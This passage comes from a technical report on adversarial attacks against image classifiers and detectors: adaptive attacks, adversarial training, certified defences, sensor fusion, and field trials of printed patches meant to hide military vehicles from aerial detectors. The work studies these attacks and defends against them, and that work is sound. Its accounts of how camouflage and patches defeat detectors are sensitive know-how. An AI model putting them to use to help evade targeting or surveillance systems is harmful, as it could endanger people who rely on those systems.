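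A test can also be weak because it attacks the wrong part of the system. OSAD's designers tested this defence's detector by attacking the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated this kind of test, classification accuracy dropped to 41.9 percent, but the detector's AUROC was still 81.3. When they attacked the detector instead, its AUROC was only 54.4, while classification accuracy was 77.7 percent. Someone who saw only the first test would think the detector worked well under attack.

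In other cases the limit on changes was too small. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) warned that leading detectors "can fail catastrophically" and proposed ALOE as a substantial improvement. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, ALOE's CIFAR-10 test allowed changes of only one brightness level. The table shows ALOE's results when the limit was eight levels. A smaller limit is not wrong in itself, but results obtained under it do not apply to an attacker who can make larger changes.

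Some tests also stopped the attack too soon. A method called adversarial logit pairing seemed to extend the benefits of adversarial training to ImageNet, but when other researchers ran the same attack for longer, the added protection almost disappeared. Sehwag and colleagues got the same result with unfamiliar photographs.

All of these errors make a defence look better than it is, and a defender who wants it to work has little reason to look for them. Tramèr's conversion of detectors into classifiers can show that a claim is implausible without a new attack, but it does not identify what was wrong with the test. A failed adaptive attack does not prove that a defence is safe, because a more skilful attacker may still succeed.

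### A contest with almost no limits on the image

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a public contest to deal with these problems. Defenders would submit a model that labelled a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstained. Attackers would have full access to the model, including its training code, and could submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously agreed clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. A single confident mistake would defeat the model. The first model to go 90 days undefeated would win half the prize money.

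The organisers chose an easy task so that any failure would be due to the attack and not to the difficulty of the question. People can reliably tell a bird from a bicycle, and existing models could already do so perfectly on ordinary test images. The organisers planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks, but expected many entries to pass it with defences tailored to those attacks. The paper is a proposal, so it gives the rules but doesn't report a winner.

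These rules are closer to the case of a painted truck than a limit of 8 brightness levels is, because the attacker can change as much as they like as long as people still recognise the object. But they set a much lower standard than an operator would need. To qualify, a model had to answer correctly on 80 percent of a set of ordinary pictures, but it could then abstain on every hostile one without penalty. A model could therefore win the contest and still be useless against an opponent who only wanted to stop it from answering.

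### What direct access assumes

In most of these experiments, the attacker knows the model's parameters, can set each pixel to an exact value, and can try again as often as necessary before anyone sees the result. Attacks are usually less successful when one of these advantages is missing. Sitawarin and colleagues made altered logos that got the intended label 85.71 percent of the time on the network they were designed for, but only 14.28 percent of the time on a second network trained on the same traffic signs. Galil and El-Yaniv averaged EfficientNet's error rate over every possible confidence threshold and got 6.9 percent without an attack. With the same limit on changes in both attacks, the average was 55.3 percent when the attacker had full knowledge and 18.5 percent when the attacker had to work from other networks and could see only the target's labels.

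Success with direct access should be an upper bound on what a less informed opponent can achieve with the same method and the same limit on changes, because an experimenter with full knowledge and control can do anything that opponent can. The bound does not apply if the opponent can make larger changes, as someone painting a truck can.

An average digital success rate can understate what an opponent can achieve by picking the best example. In the *DARTS* study, only 3.33 percent of the digital versions of one kind of altered sign deceived the second network. The researchers printed two signs of this kind that had done well in simulation and drove a camera past them. The second network gave the better one the label the attacker intended in 97.71 percent of the frames in which the system detected the sign.

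The networks in these experiments are also mostly small by current standards, and none is a vision-language model. The experiments' success rates are evidence of a type of weakness, but they are not reliable estimates for the newest systems.

A wrong label may also do more or less harm than its effect on a benchmark score suggests. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) fed false detections directly to the planning software of a simulated car, without using images. They found errors that scored very well on standard perception measures but still made the planners fail, for example by causing a collision. These harmful errors were isolated cases among the many possible errors, which suggests that accidental faults would seldom produce them. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the study does not show whether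 any image, digital or painted, could cause them.

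## Experiments on defences against hostile inputs

A defender can change the model so that altered images affect it less, or add checks around the model so that a wrong label does less harm. Researchers have tested the first approach far more thoroughly. On some standard tests, the best networks now label most altered images correctly, while an ordinary network labels almost none correctly. But nearly all of these results assume a limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel, and painting an object easily exceeds the usual limits.

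### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst altered version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one problem nested inside another:

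min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as shifting every pixel value by at most 8 levels, and E is the average over the training distribution. The attacker looks for the most damaging allowed change (the inner maximum), while the developer chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that change (the outer minimum). The training program alternates between searching for damaging versions of a batch of images and adjusting the weights to label them correctly.

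If the loss were close to zero for every allowed change, no allowed attack could succeed. But nobody can compute the maximum loss for a large network, so the guarantee depends on how well a search can find it. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the highest losses were all similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network able to resist this search would resist any attack that uses the same kind of information. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 46 percent of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

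Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, probably because it pushes a network away from faint clues that together may be informative when no one is tampering with them. An attacker can exploit such clues by shifting them all at once. Suppose a model adds up 1,000 faint clues, each a pixel value between 0 and 1 with a weight of 0.01. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.03 in the harmful direction changes the total by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3. If the model relied on one strong clue with a weight of 1, the same shift would change the total by only 0.03.

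RobustBench, the main public ranking of such defences, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking with ordinary ones. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the most robust model on each of three tests.

| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, attacked | Best ordinary model, no attack |
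|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. The best ordinary models have different designs from the robust ones, which explains part of the gap between the third column and the last. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

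Whether the robust model is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attacks happen. If the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7 percent of the images are hostile. On CIFAR-100, the break-even point is about 32 percent. These figures weight all errors equally, so the robust model is worthwhile at much lower attack rates for an operator who fears one successful deception more than several routine mistakes.

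The same method produced all three leading models. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a step to networks that had already had adversarial training, without changing their weights. The step replaces any internal value close to its average over the training images with that average. For example, if a value averages 2 and the step covers 0.2 on either side, 2.1 becomes 2, while 2.5 stays the same. Small variations around the average carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit many of them at once. The step raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 2.6 points on the three tests and barely affected ordinary accuracy.

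A step that ignores small variations also makes it harder for an attacker to find small changes that would help, which may account for part of this gain. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack, which reduces this concern. RobustBench's maintainers still invite adaptive attacks on every entry, because developers can tune a defence to a fixed test without making it safer.

### How far more training could go

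Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether more computing power would solve the problem. Searching for damaging changes makes each step of adversarial training about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted the results to a formula:

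L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants that describe how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Their best network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, reached 74 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula predicts that accuracy would level off near 90 percent. Matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This prediction is uncertain because it extends far beyond the data, and a better training method would change it, but it suggests that relying on more computation alone is a poor plan.

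In a small study by the same researchers, people also scored only about 90 percent on the attacked images. The attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted, but the benchmark still counts that label as correct. The leading CIFAR-10 model is therefore about 15 points short of human performance, though it is about 25 points short of a perfect score.

Adversarial training helps less with images that are unlike the training data from the start. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90 percent confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated in how many independent ways the resulting images varied:

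d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, d is 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because one direction has most of the variance. For CIFAR-10 images, D is 3,072. Real photographs of one kind of object had a d of about 10, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one label had a d of about 3,060. For the most robust of the 18 networks tested, d for such images was still about 250.

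Most of these images looked like noise to a person. Recognisable dogs, horses and deer appeared only for a few labels in the most robust networks. Adversarial training therefore reduces the range of meaningless images that a network accepts, but leaves it far larger than the range of real images. Sehwag and colleagues similarly found that an adversarially trained network resisted attacks much better when they started from ordinary test images than when they started from noise. These results do not show how often a camera would record such meaningless images.

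Many developers cannot easily use adversarial training because they build on an image encoder that someone else trained. In the vision-language model PaliGemma, for example, the encoder is a fixed component, and *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that adversarial training would require retraining the whole model. The paper instead proposes dithering the image before the encoder receives it. Dithering rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, which disturbs an attacker's finely tuned alterations but keeps the picture recognisable. An attacker who knows about the rounding can take it into account, so tests of such defences have to include adaptive attacks.

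### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training leaves open whether a better attack exists. Randomised smoothing gives a certificate instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, run an ordinary classifier on every noisy copy, and give the label that comes up most often. The noise has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the most common label with probability pA and the next most common with probability pB, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer, where

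R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90 percent of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is (0.5 / 2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Altering the image by some amount moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is small compared with σ, so the classifier must still give the original label to many copies in the new cloud. In the worst possible case, a flat boundary separates the two labels and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. The probability of the original label then falls from pA to

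Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − distance/σ)

With the numbers above, moving the image by 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.61, so the original label is still the most likely. Moving it by 0.64 lowers the probability to one half. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

The certificate holds against an attacker who knows everything about the model and the defence. It also does not depend on the classifier's design, so it works for large networks that other certification methods could not handle. However, the classifier loses accuracy because it has to work on very noisy pictures. The table gives the ImageNet results for the best noise level at each radius. A certified answer is correct and provably stable within that radius.

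| Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The same type of network scores about 76 percent with standard training, so even the mildest noise level costs around 9 points.

Certification is also slow because the system has to estimate the probabilities from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to be 99.9 percent sure of each certificate, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on a graphics processor from 2018. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of only about 4σ.

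Later researchers put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier, so the classifier needed no special training. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested versions of this approach with a classifier that scored 88.6 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Denoising each copy five times and taking a vote raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy.

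### Why the guarantee does not cover a repainted vehicle

The radius is a distance, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.0 would allow a change of 255 levels in one value, 25 levels in each of 100 values, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. An attacker who spread a change of 0.64 evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels would move each value by less than half a level.

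Suppose that a truck fills 100 by 100 pixels of such a picture and that new paint changes each of its 30,000 colour values by 100 levels, or 0.39. The distance is 0.39 × √30,000, or about 68. This is more than 100 times the radius of 0.64 and more than 20 times the largest radius in the table. If the truck filled only 10 by 10 pixels, the distance would still be about 6.8. The change of 100 levels is also far above the limit of 8 levels in adversarial training.

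A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A system can label a photograph of the painted truck "bus" and correctly certify that no small change to the photograph would alter this label. In the field, no one has a matching photograph of the unpainted truck to show that the paint changed the label.

Some certificates guarantee a correct label however an attacker changes a small area of the image. In 2022, Chong Xiang and colleagues certified correct labels for 62.1 percent of ImageNet images against any change within one square covering 2 percent of the picture. Accuracy on images that had not been attacked was 83.9 percent. Their method masks different parts of the image in turn and checks whether the answers agree. It suits defending against a sticker on a road sign, but not against a truck painted all over, because no part of the vehicle is left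 unaltered.

### Detectors that resist attack

In 2020 Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein introduced GOOD, an OOD detector with a certificate, meaning a proven limit on how confident the classifier can become about any slightly altered version of an unfamiliar image. GOOD calculates the range that each internal value could take across those alterations. For example, if a unit doubles an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then subtracts another that lies between 0.2 and 0.4, its output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper limit on the final confidence, and training lowers this limit for a large set of sample outliers.

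The ranges grow looser with each layer, which restricts the network's design and reduces accuracy. Two years later the same three researchers proposed ProoD, which certifies only a small separate detector and combines it with an ordinary classifier:

p(y|x) = p(y|x, familiar) × p(familiar|x) + (1/K) × p(unfamiliar|x)

K is the number of labels. If the certificate proves that p(familiar|x) cannot exceed 0.2, then with K = 10 the combined confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, however certain the classifier is. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would always reject the image. This design kept the classifier's accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the certificates covered changes of only about 2.5 brightness levels. They stop an unfamiliar image from passing as familiar, but they do not stop an attacker from making a familiar image look unfamiliar.

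Other detectors have no certificate and rely on harder training examples. ATOM repeatedly picks the sample outliers that are hardest for the current detector and trains on altered versions of them. RODEO uses an image generator to produce outliers that resemble the familiar images. AROS uses feature vectors instead of outlier images, sampling them from the sparse edges of the training data. It also processes features with equations designed to return a disturbed input to a stable point.

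Hossein Mirzaei and Mackenzie Mathis, who designed AROS, reported in 2024 that it raised AUROC under attack from 37.8 to 80.1 percent with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. With the collections swapped, AUROC rose from 29.0 to 67.0 percent. These gains are large, and the pairing is hard because both collections contain small photographs of everyday things. But 67 percent is much closer to guessing, which scores 50 percent, than to perfect detection, and the figures depend on which attacks the designers tried.

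Raghuram and colleagues also point out that detectors trained on known attacks often fail against new kinds. Their own detector uses only ordinary images. At every layer of the network, it finds the training images most similar to the new one and counts their labels. If a picture the network labels "truck" has mostly ships as neighbours halfway through the network, something is probably wrong. The detector works out how unusual the counts would be for a familiar image and combines the results from all layers. An attacker then has to make the image look normal at every layer, which seems harder than fooling only the output. But Tramèr's analysis suggests that the adaptive attack Raghuram and colleagues used was too weak to show how much harder it is.

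### Several sensors and several image scales

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a camera system and a thermal system each miss 10 percent of trucks, independently of each other, and each raise a false alarm on 5 percent of empty scenes. The operator can act when either system reports a truck, or only when both do.

| Rule | Trucks missed | False alarms | Trucks missed if paint defeats the camera |
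|---|---|---|---|
| Either system reports | 1% | 9.75% | 10% |
| Both systems agree | 19% | 0.25% | 100% |

Acting when either sensor reports a target makes paint much less useful to the opponent but causes more false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree protects civilians better against a mistake by one of them, but lets an opponent hide a truck by deceiving whichever is easier to fool. Adding a sensor therefore makes a system harder to deceive only if the rule for combining reports suits the threat.

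The 1 percent in the first row also assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If some condition, such as thick smoke, hides 5 percent of trucks from both sensors, the system must miss at least 5 percent. An opponent can create such a condition on purpose. In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues designed objects whose shape hid them from a car's camera and its laser scanner at the same time. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across several types of object and methods of combining the two sensors. Paint alone would be less likely to fool both sensors, because a laser scanner measures shape.

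A second source of information may also be unrelated to the fault. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, one monitor used the aircraft's position and angle, which could come from satellite navigation and motion sensors. When the researchers blurred the pictures or added fog, those readings stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect either change.

Using one camera at several resolutions is cheaper than adding a sensor. Finely tuned changes may disappear when the system shrinks the picture, while the object stays recognisable. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan combined predictions from several noisy, rescaled copies of an image and from several layers of a network. In an early evaluation, their method reached 62 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, without any adversarial training. Jie Zhang and colleagues then showed that the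 randomness and averaging had mainly made it harder for the attack to find changes that worked. Their adaptive attack cut accuracy to below 15 percent on both datasets. All the copies come from the same picture, so an attacker can look for a change that survives every rescaling, such as a broad painted stripe, which requires no calculation.

### Tracking over time

A system that follows an object through a video can combine detections from several frames. Suppose that a detector misses a truck in 20 percent of frames, independently in each frame, and that the system reports the truck if at least three of five frames contain a detection. The system then misses only about 6 percent of trucks. If the detector instead misses the same 20 percent of trucks in every frame because of their paint, the system still misses 20 percent.

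Object tracking can protect a vision system against attackers who ignore it. In a 2020 study, Yunhan Jia and colleagues attacked the detector in a simulated driving system that also tracked objects. Attacks aimed at the detector alone succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. Attacks that took the tracker into account succeeded almost every time and needed to alter only about three frames on average. The tracker predicts where an object will move next, so a few false positions at the right moment can send its estimate in the wrong direction, and it takes a while to recover.

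Dario and colleagues also list monitors that look for inconsistencies over time, such as an object that disappears for one frame or keeps changing its label. Such a monitor catches unstable errors but misses a wrong label that stays the same. The altered logos that Sitawarin and colleagues tested were still classified as the attacker's intended traffic sign under most simulated changes of angle and light. Changing labels can also disrupt tracking, as in the 2018 Uber collision, where the car's software discarded the pedestrian's past positions whenever it changed her label.

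### Human review and retraining

The main argument for having people review uncertain images is that they seldom make the same mistakes as a model. But in the study of objects in odd poses, people did far worse when they saw each image for only a fraction of a second, so a reviewer's accuracy also depends on how much time the workload allows for each image.

Defending the model can also make the reviewer's task harder. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people scored 90 percent on attacks against a highly robust network, and earlier research found that attacks on robust networks deceive people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An attacker who has to defeat a more robust model ends up changing features that people also rely on, so the reviewer may be unsure about the same images that fooled the model. This is less of a problem for a truck with bright stripes, which a person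 can easily recognise once the system sends the picture for review.

Retraining on new examples has produced some of the largest improvements of any defence. In experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, retraining on a few thousand altered photographs cut the success rate of one attack by more than four fifths. Further training also recovered much of the accuracy lost on LAION-C's distorted images. In both cases, the researchers had many examples of exactly the kind of input the model would be tested on.

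An opponent who changes the pattern after each update can make those examples obsolete. If the defender needs 30 days to collect pictures, label them, retrain and install the new model, and the opponent then needs 10 days to notice and repaint, the model is out of date for 30 days in every 40. Cutting the defender's delay to 5 days reduces this to 5 days in every 15. The speed of retraining may therefore matter as much as the accuracy it achieves.

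### The cost of caution

A system that abstains more readily is harder to trick into a wrong answer but easier to stop from answering. Suppose that a model with two labels, truck and bus, identifies an ordinary truck with a confidence of 0.9. The score for truck is then 2.20 higher than the score for bus. An attacker can reduce this gap until the system abstains, or reverse it until the system confidently reports a bus. The table shows how much the attacker must change the gap in each case.

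| Confidence threshold | Change needed to make the system abstain | Change needed to get "bus" accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.35 | 3.04 |
| 0.85 | 0.46 | 3.93 |

Raising the threshold makes deception 29 percent harder and stopping the system 66 percent easier. The two changes add up to 4.39 in both rows, which is twice the original gap, so moving the threshold only shifts protection from one aim to the other. To make both harder, the developer has to improve the model so that the original gap is larger or harder to change.

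Adversarial training makes the gap harder for an attacker to change, but it also tends to lower confidence. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks are typically 60 to 70 percent confident in their correct answers on CIFAR-10, compared with 95 percent or more for standard networks. The confidence threshold therefore has to be reset for each model. If an operator replaced a standard network with a robust one and kept a threshold of 0.7, the system would reject many correct answers even without an attack.

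Certificates do not remove the problem. A smoothed classifier abstains when no label clearly leads among the noisy copies, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can cause this within the certified radius. In the earlier example, where the radius was 0.64, a change of 0.51 could lower the leading label's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. At Cohen and colleagues' usual standard of certainty, a 60 to 40 split among 100 copies is too close for the system to answer, but a 6,000 to 4,000 split among 10,000 copies is decisive. Using 10,000 copies can therefore prevent some abstentions, though each answer takes about 100 times as long. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the increase reduced abstentions from 12 to 1 percent.

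Monitors that reject unfamiliar pictures can fail in the same way under a much cruder attack. When Dario and colleagues put their runway pictures moderately out of focus, the monitor of picture properties rejected every one, although the runway detector was still right on 58 percent. An opponent who could blur the camera's view would not need to know anything about the network. If the monitor rejected the pictures, a pilot who could see the runway could take over, but an aircraft with no pilot and no other means of finding the runway would have to abandon the landing.

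## Outdoor trials and tests of commercial systems

Most of the attacks described so far have been tested only on computers. In the few outdoor trials of printed patterns, the effects have mostly been weaker and less predictable.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US research organisation RAND, assesses how much such attacks should worry the US Department of Defense. In its imagined scenario, an army uses software to search camera images, radar images and intercepted communications for one valuable enemy vehicle, and people check whatever the software reports. The enemy wants the software to miss the vehicle. The study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies. It does not cover decoys, which cause false alarms.

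### How much the attacker has to know

In the first RAND test, which was digital, the researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 73 percent accuracy, then altered the test images under five assumptions about what the attacker knew. An attacker without a copy of the network must train a substitute, design the alterations using the substitute, and hope they also work on the original.

| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy under attack |
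|---|---|
| Neither the network's design nor its training data | 18% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design and the training data | 10% |
| Everything, including the network's weights | 8% |

Random guessing among ten labels would be 10 percent accurate, so even the least informed attacker made the network nearly useless. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, the network's accuracy rose only from 18 to 20 percent. The attacker did much better than in the *DARTS* study, where altered logos mostly failed on a second network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's images may be so uniform that any network trained on them makes a good substitute. Two armies' collections of truck pictures would probably differ more.

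The attack also changed every pixel directly. An opponent in the field would have to break into the army's computers to do that, and could then do more damage in other ways. The researchers therefore assumed that a real opponent would have to change the vehicle or its surroundings.

### A Jeep under a drone

For the outdoor test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote site with dense foliage and open desert while a photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They used three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images, and designed printed patches with full knowledge of all three. In digital tests, the patches cut detection rates to nearly zero.

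Outdoors, the patches worked unreliably. At about 100 feet (30 metres), they could shift the box that a detector drew. In the published examples, the detector reported the Jeep as two objects. An operator who only wanted to know whether a vehicle was there would still have received an alarm. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns clearly.

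The test conditions were difficult for both the patches and the detectors. None of the three detectors had a label for Jeeps, two were not built for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch, but all three still located the Jeep in most of the unpatched frames. The study illustrates the patches' effect with sample frames but gives no success rate for each height, so the 100-foot limit is approximate.

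The limit also depends on the camera. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a formula for how much of a pattern survives:

ρ = Rg/s

R is the number of squares across the pattern, s is the pattern's width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. ρ is the number of pattern squares that fit across the width of one pixel. With 256 squares across 2 metres and pixels that cover 5.6 centimetres, ρ is about 7, so the camera blends about seven squares into one pixel in each direction. The whole pattern is about 36 pixels wide. Flying twice as high with the same lens reduces this to 18, but a lens with twice the focal length brings it back to 36.

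Zhang and colleagues extrapolate from their trial to reconnaissance aircraft many kilometres away and conclude that an opponent would need patches at least as large as football fields, which no truck could carry. This conclusion seems too strong because distant aircraft use longer lenses, and a camera that shows a truck in enough detail to identify its type will also show some of its paint. The defender still has an advantage, because a detector may recognise a vehicle's outline from fewer pixels than a finely detailed pattern needs. The need for large patches also offers less protection to a small attack drone, which must come within 30 metres of its target to hit it.

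### One frame in a hundred

The RAND researchers argue that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. If the patch defeats the detector in 99 percent of frames, the detector still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average in video recorded at 30 frames a second. They consider that enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes uncorrelated errors, as disclosed in a note in the study. Under that assumption, the chance of at least one detection is 63 percent within 3.3 seconds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95 percent within 10 seconds. However, successive video frames show almost the same scene from almost the same angle, so a detector that misses a vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

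Correlation between frames bunches the detections together without changing their average rate of one per 100 frames. If they come in one-second runs of 30 frames, the runs start 100 seconds apart on average. In the extreme case, the patch hides the vehicle throughout 99 journeys and fails throughout the hundredth.

Isolated detections are also hard to use. The tracking rule in an earlier example required detections in three of five frames. If each frame has an independent 1 percent chance of a detection, only about one in 100,000 five-frame groups meets that rule. An operator who acted on single detections instead would also have to act on single false alarms. If the detector raised a false alarm in 1 percent of empty frames, it would report a vehicle as often on an empty road as when the hidden vehicle was there.

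### Radar and retraining

The third RAND test simulated synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from along an aircraft's path into a detailed image. Metal reflectors appear as bright spots in these images. The researchers trained a detector to find vehicles and classify each as one of ten military types, and it scored a mean average precision of 57 percent. Adding the simulated echo of a small reflector to each vehicle cut the score to 32 percent. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no measurable effect.

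After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors on the vehicles, its score returned to 56 percent. They expect that larger reflectors could hide a vehicle completely, but did not test any. They also point out that a bright spot could lead the defender to send a camera for a closer look.

A defender can retrain only against attacks it has noticed. Zhang and colleagues accept that this puts the defender at a disadvantage when an attack causes missed detections, and recommend that people look for patterns in the software's failures. They also recommend combining different sensors, though the usual reservations about simple voting apply.

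### Newer trials from the air

The three detectors in the Jeep trial shared a design from 2015. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tested four recent generations of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. The researchers digitally covered the clothes of computer-generated people with camouflage-like patterns. With random patterns, a YOLO detector's average precision was between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the colours. Patterns optimised against that detector lowered its average precision to between 0.26 and 0.29.

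The optimised patterns also affected detectors they were not designed for, with an average loss ranging from 0.18 for the most robust to 0.51 for the least. Newer designs have therefore not removed the weakness, at least in simulation. However, replacing the patterns' colours largely removed the effect, which survived changes to a single colour only if they were small. Printing and sunlight also change colours, which could weaken the patterns in physical use. The researchers left physical tests for later and state that they do not claim the patterns would hide a real person.

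In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested printed patches outdoors. They filmed three cars from the height of a ten-storey building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at about 60 metres. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the detector, an older version of YOLO. With a patch present, the detector's average objectness score was roughly 20% to 75% of its normal value, depending on the patch and the conditions.

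Both heights are well above RAND's limit of 100 feet, so that limit does not apply generally. But a detector can still report an object after its score drops. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5, a ratio of 0.75 lowers the score to about 0.68, which is still high enough to report, while a ratio of 0.20 lowers it to 0.18, and the detector misses the car. An average can also hide variation between frames, since a ratio of 0.5 could mean that every score halved or that half of them fell to zero.

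The digital part of the same study also tested random, unoptimised patches as a control. The detector's mean average precision was 56 percent on unaltered images, 20 to 40 percent with random patches and 4 to 11 percent with optimised ones. Covering part of a car therefore caused much of the drop, whatever the pattern. The outdoor scores include this effect because they compare cars with a patch to cars without one. The patch arrangement that lowered scores most in the digital tests did not do so outdoors.

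Shrestha and colleagues used controls more extensively, comparing every result with that of a control patch of the same size. In simulated aerial images, they tested four detectors and several segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. For the detectors, the optimised pattern raised the attack's success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from the presence of a patch on the vehicle rather than its pattern.

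They then photographed printed decals and found no sign that the attack carried over to the physical world. This is weak evidence that the attack fails, because the test could rule out only success rates above 13.3 percent, and their simulation had predicted 12.1 percent. A small number of trials produces this kind of limit. For example, no successes in 21 independent trials would rule out rates above 13.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but an attack with a true rate of 12.1 percent would also fail all 21 times in about 7 percent of such tests.

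Other researchers disagree on how well such patches transfer. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Du and colleagues put patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack transferred. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patches became less effective with distance. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks on overhead detectors were much harder than earlier conditions had suggested, but Hartnett also worked on the RAND study, so neither study independently confirms the other.

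### Detecting the patch itself

A pattern that hides a vehicle from one detector may help another find it. Van Etten tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) at a laboratory of In-Q-Tel, a US non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies. Van Etten digitally added ten patches from earlier studies to satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches instead of the aircraft.

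On 1,029 test images, the detector scored an F1 of 0.999. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A detector with 90 hits, 10 false alarms and 30 misses would score 180/220, or 0.82, and a perfect one would score 1. An army could run such a patch detector alongside its vehicle detector and treat any patch it finds as a sign that something is there.

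But the detector had trained on the same ten patches. Van Etten's summary of the work, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, left open whether someone could design "stealthy" patches that were harder to find. The full paper tested this on drone photographs of cars, vans, trucks and buses. Van Etten made 24 new patches, many of them partly transparent, and trained a patch detector on ten of them.

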